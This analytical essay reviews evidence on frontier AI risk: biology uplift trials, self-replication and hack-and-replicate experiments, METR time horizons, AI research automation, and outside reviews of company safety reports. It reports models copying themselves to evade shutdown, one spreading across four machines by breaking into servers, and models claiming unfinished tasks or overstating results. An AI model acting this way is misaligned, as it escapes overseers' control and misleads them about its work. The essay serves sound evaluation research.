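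The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models scored 49% and assisted novices scored 25%. Participants sometimes rejected good answers or failed to ask for them. A model's test score can therefore overstate what its users achieve, and practised users may do better than the inexperienced ones in a trial.

Zhang and colleagues also reported that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. But the questions came from tests, and a safeguard that allows a troubleshooting question might still block an explicit request for help with a weapon.

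### Trials with experts

AI companies have run their own uplift trials, most of which assessed written plans. Anthropic's early trials with novices had about eight to ten participants, according to Zhang and colleagues, and the results contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. In a later trial of Claude Opus 4.5, people with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a virus reconstruction exercise with the model as with the internet alone.

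The system card Anthropic published with its model Mythos Preview in April 2026 describes a trial in which 33 biologists with doctorates wrote protocols for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders judged that none of the protocols was fully workable. Anthropic designed and ran the trial, and outsiders cannot repeat it without the tasks and the marking scheme.

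These findings look inconsistent when a headline reduces each to whether AI "helps with bioweapons":

| Trial | People | Outcome | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Completed three laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Correct answers on a computer | about 5% | over 17% |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 33 biologists with doctorates | Score for a written protocol | 0.37 | 0.64 |

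The two novice studies used nearly the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so their results differ mainly because of the tasks. Participants could copy answers to written questions from a chatbot, but they had to grow healthy cells themselves. Novices with AI also still answered more than four fifths of Zhang and colleagues' questions incorrectly. If AI is right three times as often as the internet but still usually wrong on hard questions, that could explain both results, because a single mistake can make a laboratory task fail.

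Anthropic's trial differs in almost every other respect. Its biologists could recognise a bad answer and ask a better question, and they had models from 2026. Its graders also gave partial credit, whereas Active Site's main outcome did not. A protocol that earns 64% of the marks may still fail in a laboratory. AI could therefore improve planning but give little or no help with completing laboratory work, at least to novices using models from 2025.

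### What forecasters expected

Active Site also had people predict the result before it was known. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for the Forecasting Research Institute. The table gives each group's median prediction of the share of participants who would complete the core tasks.

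| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Every group overestimated both figures. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 16% is hard to reconcile with the result. If the true rate had been 16%, the chance of four or fewer completions out of 77 would have been less than 1%.

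It is harder to say whether the forecasters were wrong about the effect of AI. The superforecasters expected it to double the completion rate, and a trial of this size would have detected a rise from 8% to 16% less than half the time. The virologists' predictions were the worst overall, but they expected the smallest relative benefit, from 30% to 40%. They mainly overestimated how easily beginners would learn the work, with or without AI. The survey included only 17 virologists, so the comparison between groups is rough.

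The result slightly lowered forecasters' estimates of the risk. Before the trial reported, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cost a trillion dollars. Of the 65 forecasters who took a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, they put the risk at 0.7%. Parry and colleagues take this to mean that the forecasters consider the trial relevant to real danger. There is almost no track record for such an event, and the trial cannot show whether the forecasts are right.

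### Whether novices were the right people to test

Some critics objected that Active Site had tested the wrong people, because specialists know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so they are likely to benefit from a model before beginners do. Past attackers also tended to have training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and a senior researcher in biological defence probably carried out the American anthrax attacks of 2001. On this view, uplift to novices is a late warning, because models will already have given dangerous help to people with partial expertise.

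The main reason to study novices is that there are so many of them. In the United States, people without a doctorate in biology outnumber those with one by more than a thousand to one. If the wish to kill on a large scale is equally rare in both groups, nearly everyone who has it is a novice, and a tool that made novices capable would greatly increase the number of potential attackers. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, October 2026) added that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The paper based this argument on the experience of SecureBio's scientists and reported no new experiment.

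The two concerns call for different trials, and Active Site's trial addressed only the one about novices. It also left out parts of a real attempt. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made the work easier, but they could not ask anyone for help online, which made it harder. The three tasks were separate exercises, so completing them all was not the same as carrying out a whole project.

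There is less evidence about experts than about beginners. The OpenAI trial of 2024 and the Anthropic trials suggest that AI helps specialists at least as much as beginners on written tasks, but there was no known wet-lab trial with experts by mid-2026. Experts are harder to recruit, and their abilities vary much more because they range from new postdoctoral researchers to heads of laboratories. Researchers could reduce the effect of this variation by having each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order, and comparing each person's two results.

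### Results that arrive late

Active Site's participants finished on 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared 180 days later, on 18 February 2026. Most of the trial used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and participants had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only in the last weeks. By the time the paper appeared, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Hong and colleagues therefore called their work a measure of mid-2025 models and warned against using it to estimate the worst that leading models could do.

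The delay weakens negative findings more than positive ones. If a trial finds that an older model helps people, a newer one probably does too, unless its safeguards are better, but a finding of no large effect becomes out of date as models improve. Zhang and colleagues' result therefore remains more relevant to current models than Active Site's, even though its design was weaker and both trials tested models from the same period.

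A member of the trial team wrote in an essay for METR that four new frontier models came out during the trial. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so such a trial cannot fit into a normal release schedule. The essay proposes running a trial about every six months and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. This proposal does not settle what policymakers should do before trial results are available.

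The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a common biology test, so money is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. The trial also required four people's full attention for more than a year. Most of the costs are fixed, so a later trial could add a newer model to the comparison fairly cheaply.

New trials began in the second half of 2026. In a recruitment notice, *Research Protocol Technician*, Active Site sought people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI from 24 September to 20 November. The tasks again included growing cells and assembling DNA. Active Site offered a bonus of up to $2,400, which may partly address the complaint that people paid by the hour try less hard than a determined attacker would.

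The notice also mentions about 40 fellow researchers. If they are the whole trial, with 20 in each group, and about 6.6% again succeed without AI, almost 40% would have to succeed with AI for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each of the two daily shifts has a separate 40, about 27% would have to succeed with AI. The forecasters expected only 7% to do so in a 2026 repeat. A trial of either size would detect a very large improvement but could easily miss a moderate one, unless the researchers again measure progress on individual steps.

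A second project may begin to fill the gap in evidence about people above novice level. Active Site's advertisement *Molecular Biology Associate* sought people with at least three months of independent research experience to assemble DNA using AI tools such as Claude Code, for terms ending as late as 18 December. These people have relevant skills, though few would count as experts. The advertisement does not mention a comparison group working without AI. If there is none, the project could show what such people achieve with AI but not how much AI contributes.

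Neither project had published results by early December. Active Site is also looking for ways to shorten the wait for results. MATS's *Active Site*, a page from a training programme for AI safety researchers, proposes using the 2026 data to model how the same participants would have done with a different AI, or to build a simulated laboratory for testing each new AI release. Both methods need checking against physical experiments, since a simulation built from the 2026 participants' mistakes may miss new ways of succeeding or failing.

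In the meantime, companies continue to publish test scores. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduced 100 tasks in which models interpret raw data from routine experiments, including ambiguous images and failed runs. These tasks are closer than exam questions to the problems that Active Site's novices failed to solve. But the models work alone, so even a higher score wouldn't show what a person in a laboratory would do with the answers.

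## Repeating and extending experiments on autonomy

While the biology trials measured what people achieve with a model's help, experiments on autonomy measure what a model achieves on its own when given a goal, such as copying itself to another computer, finishing a long piece of work or carrying out AI research. Researchers have seldom rerun one another's autonomy experiments. More often they have tested the same claim in a different way, by adding a step that an earlier test left out or by moving to another kind of task.

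### The Fudan experiments on self-replication

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two freely downloadable models could copy themselves without human help. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B did so in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B in five. OpenAI and Google had recently given their own, more capable models the lowest risk rating for self-replication, so the result appeared to refute those ratings. The researchers, from Fudan University in Shanghai, warned that such systems might "form an AI species" and escape human control.

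The task was much narrower than that. The researchers told each model to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". The model could type commands, and it started in a folder that held all its parts, meaning the scaffold's code and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). A trial succeeded if a second copy was running and answering messages at the end. The model did not have to reach another computer, although the researchers said copying across a local network had also worked in an earlier round.

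The models still had to work out how their own software fitted together, which sometimes took more than 30 steps. Llama failed to do this in three trials. In one failed trial, a system shut down its own language model while trying to clear a conflict between programs. The paper also reported that the systems could use copying to avoid shutdown, but the researchers had inserted code that detected the shutdown signal and ordered the model to copy itself first.

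Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, widened the test to 32 models and made it somewhat harder. Each model now had to move to a separate container, a sealed-off environment that behaves like another computer. The researchers supplied a container with a graphics processor (GPU), the address for requesting it, the login details and ready-made scripts for starting the software. They deliberately left some programs off the installation list, so the model had to notice what was missing.

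Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best two each succeeded seven times, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 40% to 89%. Qwen2.5-14B, which can run on a personal computer, succeeded three times. The count of 11 may be too low, since a model with a true success rate as high as 26% could plausibly fail all ten trials. The 2025 paper replicates the earlier result, but it is not an independent test because the same group ran both studies.

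In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, one commenter called the copying "just another programming task". Others pointed out that the researchers had given the model pre-written scripts, that ordinary computer viruses have copied themselves for decades, and that a model spreading in the real world would have to pay for computers or break into them. Another commenter replied that the best models of the time were already close to being able to do both.

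The Fudan results therefore don't show that OpenAI and Google misreported their own models' results. The companies used different tasks, some of which involved a Bitcoin wallet or a commercial cloud account. The Fudan group also could not test those models, because a "copy" of a model that runs on OpenAI's servers would stop working when OpenAI switched it off. But Pan and colleagues fairly complained that the companies had published too little about their scaffolds for anyone to tell whether their models failed because of weak elicitation.

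### RepliBench and its latest scores

AISI tested the missing steps separately. AISI's *RepliBench*, from 2025, divides self-replication into four parts, with 20 families of tasks between them:

| Part | Example of a task | Results in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights past security measures | Failed against more realistic defences |
| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud account, pass an identity check | Good at using cloud providers' websites, but no model passed the identity check |
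| Replicating onto computers | Deploy working copies across a network | Struggled |
| Persistence | Keep control of a network of machines | Struggled to set up lasting copies from scratch |

The best model had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of nine. This standard is lenient, since a model that succeeds on 6.7% of attempts has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

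AISI concluded that a model that fails some of the parts probably cannot replicate in the real world, but that a model that passes them all might still fail to combine them. A low score doesn't always show inability, because some models claimed to have finished tasks they had not attempted, and others noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue.

AISI's latest published RepliBench scores appear to be those in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. An average of 60% is still far from a complete escape, since a model with a 60% chance at each of four independent stages would get through all four only 13% of the time. The tested models did better than average at obtaining money and computers and worse at the later stages. AISI judged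 that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The tested models are now more than a year old.

### Adding the break-in

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) added one of the steps that critics of the Fudan work had found missing. The team works at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI. The models had to break into a test server, take login details from it, and set up a working copy of a language model there. The last two columns give the share of attempts that produced a working copy.

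| Model | Released | Excluding refusals | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2026 | 33% | 27% |

Excluding refusals makes sense for a claim about capability, since a determined user can often reword a request until the model complies. Only the Qwen models replicated themselves in the strict sense, because the Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights and installed copies of a Qwen model instead.

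In the most striking run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others in 2 hours 41 minutes, with the four machines located in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Each copy launched the next attack without human help. One run shows that a chain is possible but is little evidence of how often one would happen. If each step succeeded independently at the 33% rate in the table, three in a row would occur about 4% of the time.

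Air and colleagues acknowledged that the targets were easy. Each had one deliberate flaw, no defensive software, and login details stored where an intruder could find them. The instructions also named the target, which already had a suitable GPU. Finding such machines on the internet would probably be the main obstacle for a real self-replicating model, and the experiment did not test this. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said they worried more about criminals using AI agents to automate known hacking techniques. The team published its code, prompts and logs, so other researchers can try to reproduce the experiment.

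Anthropic's researchers then looked at machines without expensive GPUs. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported that a small model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them, while larger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman predicted from the past rate of improvement that small models would catch up by the end of 2026. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), critics answered that the controlling model had run elsewhere, so the experiments did not show self-replication. Outsiders will soon be able to check the prediction about small models, at least on the simplified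 tests, by running those tests on the small models available in January.

The Fudan claim held up in part. Palisade's experiments confirmed, under harder conditions than Fudan's, that freely available models can make working copies of themselves. No published test has shown a model that also finds its own targets, gets past real defences and survives attempts to remove it, which is what most people would understand by crossing a "red line". Meanwhile, companies have given self-replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, OpenAI has moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release, and Anthropic has dropped it from the thresholds that trigger stricter safeguards.

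### How METR measures a time horizon

Self-replication is one particular task. The time horizon is an attempt to measure autonomy in general, on a scale that lets people compare very different tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it for METR. They paid people with relevant expertise to do a set of mostly software tasks and recorded how long each took. They then ran AI models on the same tasks and, for each model, fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

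P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half.

Suppose a model solves 80% of the tasks that take a person 15 minutes, 50% of those that take an hour and 20% of those that take four hours. The odds of success are 4 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 4. They halve each time task length doubles, so β is about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), and the horizon is one hour. The same curve predicts odds of 1 to 8, or an 11% success rate, on eight-hour tasks. If a successor has the same slope and a two-hour horizon, its success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 50% to 67%.

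The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not how long the model works, so a model with a one-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a one-hour task. The horizon also doesn't imply high reliability. In the example, a user who needed 80% success could trust the model only with tasks of up to 15 minutes.

METR's headline result was that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date, the points lay close to a straight line. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if the trend continued and applied to real work, within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month.

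They had noticed that the trend might have sped up since 2024, and METR's later figures support this. Air and colleagues cite a doubling time of roughly four months from Time Horizon 1.1, METR's January 2026 revision. Over two years, the horizon would grow 11-fold with a seven-month doubling time and 64-fold with a four-month one. *Automating AI Research* (2026), from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, gives METR's time horizon estimates as about 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. That is an 18-fold rise, or just over four doublings, in about 14 months.

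The tests have too few long tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, notes that METR's rule for fitting the trend omits models with a horizon above 16 hours. The rule excludes unreliable estimates, but it also removes the highest points, which could make recent growth look slower than it was. The paper extends the trend line to a working year of 2,000 hours, 125 times the 16-hour limit. Its error bands cover variation between models but not uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks.

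### Reanalyses and criticisms

Other researchers have used METR's data to ask whether the curve has the right shape. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), proposed a simpler model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human task time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h).

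With a one-hour horizon, this gives 80% success on 19-minute tasks, close to the 15 minutes in the earlier example. For four-hour tasks it gives 6%, compared with 20% from the logistic curve. Two curves with the same headline figure can therefore differ by a factor of three on long tasks, which matter most for claims about autonomy.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. The two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, up from 170 in METR's original study. They combined a flexible curve with the family of methods that CAISI used to score DeepSeek's model, which gives each task its own difficulty. Among tasks that took humans about 2 to 30 minutes, human time had almost no relationship to how hard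 a task was for AI. Outside that range, the relationship was close to METR's straight line.

Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The growth from GPT-4's four minutes in 2023 to o1's 40 minutes in 2024 lay mostly inside the flat stretch, so it required less improvement than the plot suggests. The later rise to 12 hours lay outside it. The reanalysis weakens METR's claim that horizons doubled steadily in the early years, but it gives no reason to think that recent progress is an illusion.

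A more basic objection is that a different mixture of tasks could give a very different horizon for the same model. AI fails at some spatial puzzles that people solve in seconds, but it can do some calculations almost instantly that take people a very long time. Ord observed that a computer could score every task in METR's original set automatically, and that AI companies' training methods work best on such tasks. METR has partly answered the objection by repeating the exercise in other domains. According to AISI, METR found broadly similar growth in mathematics, competitive programming and the visual use of computers.

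Critics also question the human completion times. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors new to METR's own code took several times as long to repair it as its maintainers did. Using contractors' times therefore makes horizons look longer than they would if measured against experienced staff, but it need not affect the growth rate. If every human time were three times too long, correcting the times would cut each horizon to a third but leave the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time would change only if the proportional error varied with task length. For example, if the proper time were proportional to the measured time raised to the power 0.8, a doubling time of four months would really be five.

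METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and a definite right answer. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness" and found that models did worse on the messier ones but were improving on them at a similar rate. This is better evidence for the trend than for any particular time horizon. Even the messiest tasks were ones that METR could write down and score.

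### The same trend in hacking

AISI's estimates for hacking are the closest to a replication of METR's trend by another organisation. AISI used METR's fitting method on its own tasks. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the time horizon for hacking rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI put the doubling time at about eight months and called this an upper bound, so growth might have been faster.

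AISI shortened its estimate to 4.7 months in early 2026, and in May it reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded that trend as well.

| | METR, mostly software | AISI, hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate published in 2025 | about 7 months | about 8 months |
| Estimate published in early 2026 | about 4 months | 4.7 months |

The agreement is impressive because the two organisations used different tasks, and METR mainly timed people to find out how long tasks take humans, while AISI asked experts for estimates. AISI also found faster progress on its own software tasks. Models almost never completed tasks of an hour or more in late 2023, but succeeded over 40% of the time by mid-2025. This roughly fits METR's horizon of 110 minutes for o3.

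The two trends are not fully independent, because both organisations tested many of the same models, assumed the same curve and used well-defined tasks. If success on such tasks overstates what models can do in ordinary work, both trends overstate it. The claim of rapid exponential growth has held for tasks of this kind, and METR's original doubling time of seven months turned out to be too long. These results don't establish how far the growth carries over to less orderly work, which people have argued about most in the case of AI research.

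### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes the definition of this as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have a full "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. It sells these models, and a reputation for fast progress helps it attract customers and investors.

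OpenAI also published a figure of 3.1 agent-workdays. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that this measured how much work the company was giving its agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The agents may not have completed all of that work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, reports a measure closer to a success rate. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

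The 46% success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks implies a horizon of roughly that length or a little less, while METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Both objections to METR's method could help explain the gap. OpenAI's tasks came from real projects, so they were probably messier. OpenAI's researchers also know their own systems, so a task that takes them two to four hours might take a contractor a day or more.

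The speed of improvement looks much more familiar. The odds of success rose by a factor of 2.85, from 0.30 in March to 0.85 in October. If the odds halve each time the task length doubles, as in the worked example, the horizon doubled about 1.5 times in seven months, or once every 4.6 months. That relationship is an assumption, and the mix of tasks may have changed. Researchers who see their agents improve will start giving them harder work, which would hide some of the progress.

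Nobody outside OpenAI can check either percentage without the list of tasks and the verdict on each. The September claim is also easier to satisfy than its name suggests, because a system that sometimes completes a well-defined task of several days would meet the definition. The November figures for two-to-four-hour tasks don't measure how often a system succeeds at tasks lasting days.

### Outside tests of AI research

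Outsiders have mostly tested whether agents can do original research, which is more ambitious than OpenAI's definition of an intern. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from October 2026, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Each had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

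Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups, so a manager who read only those would have thought the results were better than they were. Two newer models did better, although neither fully solved the task. But they already knew of the human method, so it is impossible to tell from their scores whether they invented a method or remembered one. Rohlf raised a similar objection to the 2024 GPT-4 hacking study.

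Epoch AI set a demanding standard by comparing the models with a human method already known to work. That method was selected from all the ideas researchers had tried, most of which presumably failed. A typical human researcher with the same budget might also have achieved much less than 100% of its gain. The test shows that these models could not match a very good human result, but it does not show how they compare with an ordinary researcher.

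Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), used human judges instead of a numerical score. They gave agents the central questions of two completed but unpublished papers, so the answers could not have been in the models' training data. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

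*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post presenting two case studies of this kind, explains why they are designed this way. Most benchmarks of AI research use narrow tasks on which a computer can verify success, but much of research is deciding what would count as success. The original authors understand their question better than any other judge, though they may favour their own way of answering it. Two failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 78%, so how the agents failed is more informative than the score.

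Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) produced a much more favourable result for AI. They tested the choice of experiments separately from the work of running them. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model or a human expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, and the same coding agent ran them in every case. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

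| Outside test | What the AI had to do | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Invent a training method | A successful recent human method | 15% and 2% of its gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer a paper's central question | The judgement of the paper's authors | Both rejected |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Choose experiments on a set task | The best expert attempt on each task | 2.3 times as efficient |

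*TasteVal* seems to contradict the other two, because choosing good experiments is supposed to be the part of research that AI finds hardest. This is partly because the studies used different baselines. Jaffe and Sherburn's experts were individuals working on a problem someone else had set, while Epoch AI's models had to match a method already known to work. The studies also used different models, in a year when models improved a lot within a few months. And a model that uses its experiments well can still overstate a weak result or fail to produce a new idea worth testing.

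Where the tests overlap, their results are fairly consistent with one another and with OpenAI's narrower claim. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do the engineering, and *TasteVal* found that the best model could outperform experts once people had defined the problem. METR's November review of Anthropic's internal data also found the clearest speed-up on well-specified tasks. Agents failed when they had to produce a new method or an answer that experts would accept. OpenAI's term "intern" is a believable description of such a system, provided that someone checks its reports.

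## Outside reviews of company reports and unpublished findings

Outsiders who can't rerun a company's internal tests can still read its evidence and judge whether the conclusion follows, but they take most of the numbers on trust. A reviewer may notice that a score of 70% is poor support for a claim of safety, but will not find out that better tools would have raised the score to 90%. Reviewers can catch more problems when a company discloses more, and companies have disclosed anything from a short published summary to a complete mathematical proof.

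### Published reports alone

*AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) examined the test results that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published with their models by mid-2025. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks the companies' safety practices, had access only to public information. The companies generally concluded that a model was not dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, but they seldom named a score that would have changed that conclusion.

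OpenAI reported four biology tests of its model o3. The model came close to the maximum score on one and matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but could not yet do so. That may have been right, but the report did not explain why expert-level scores fell short of its threshold. In hacking, OpenAI ruled out danger because its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag tasks. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and readers could not tell whether "sufficiently" meant 75% or 95%. Google DeepMind did not state a threshold for hacking either, but its results were low enough to fit its conclusion.

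If a company hasn't set a failing score, it can also change its standard without anyone noticing. When discussing Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that one biology test had become too easy for it to rule out danger. In its report on the Claude 4 models, Anthropic used the same test and put the models below the threshold, without mentioning the earlier remark.

Stein-Perlman also complained that the companies elicited their models' capabilities poorly. On part of a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor, but METR had got 0.51 from the older model. METR's score for the older model exceeded Anthropic's by ten times as much as the newer model's score exceeded the older one's in Anthropic's tests. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow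 several attempts.

The companies had a partial defence, since they had published these results when many developers published less. Anthropic had also warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, although it did not say why. One reader of the post thought very high thresholds reasonable because the tests require little of the long-term memory that real work needs. Active Site's trial later gave this view some support, since novices with o3 and Claude Opus 4 did not complete the core laboratory tasks more often than those without AI. Stein-Perlman's review was mostly about the companies' evidence, which could be inadequate even if their conclusions were true.

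The vagueness starts in the companies' own policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a nonprofit that promotes AI risk management, scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its policy used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Nuclear power is a demanding comparison for such a young industry, but a company that matched its best peer on every criterion would have scored 54%.

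### What changed in 2026

The companies' reasoning has become easier to follow. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its case on misaligned models as eight numbered claims with a list of limitations, so a critic can say which step fails. Anthropic's policy also has a numerical threshold for automated AI research, a doubling in the speed of progress. In some areas, the companies have stopped making the claim that Stein-Perlman found unsupported. OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", so it no longer argues that its best model lacks dangerous hacking ability.

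Testing has not improved as much. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but could not find one. It still judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and partly on a little extra information from Anthropic. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's own material: scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before printing it in the system card, and METR approved the final text. An outside assessment in a system card may therefore be a review of the company's material rather than a new set of tests.

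### Reviews of unredacted reports

Since 2025, Anthropic has also let METR read unpublished versions of its risk reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the full and the redacted drafts, so the reviewers knew what had been redacted.

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, citing a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey's sample was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because METR's own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a key field supported it.

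Outside reviews of company reports depend on terms the company sets. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the three METR reviewers did not change any conclusions. But when a company holds a veto, readers see only the reviews it allowed and cannot tell how many it blocked. METR expects the terms to be different in future.

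### Inside Anthropic's data

METR's most thorough review so far concerned the speed of Anthropic's research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied the company's internal records and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training measurements, computing use, staff numbers and the company's forecasts. They did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

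METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR has partnered with several AI companies and needs their cooperation, and it acknowledged that it might lose access later if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score per model. METR plotted the scores against the dates on which models became available, using the date of access for most employees where a model was never released, and compared the slopes:

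acceleration = (points per year since October 2025) / (points per year before) ≈ 1.9.

The newer slope is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier one of about 15. METR gave a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the ratio. As Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains, that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other choices in the analysis matter more:

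| Analysis of the index | Recent speed relative to earlier |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 |

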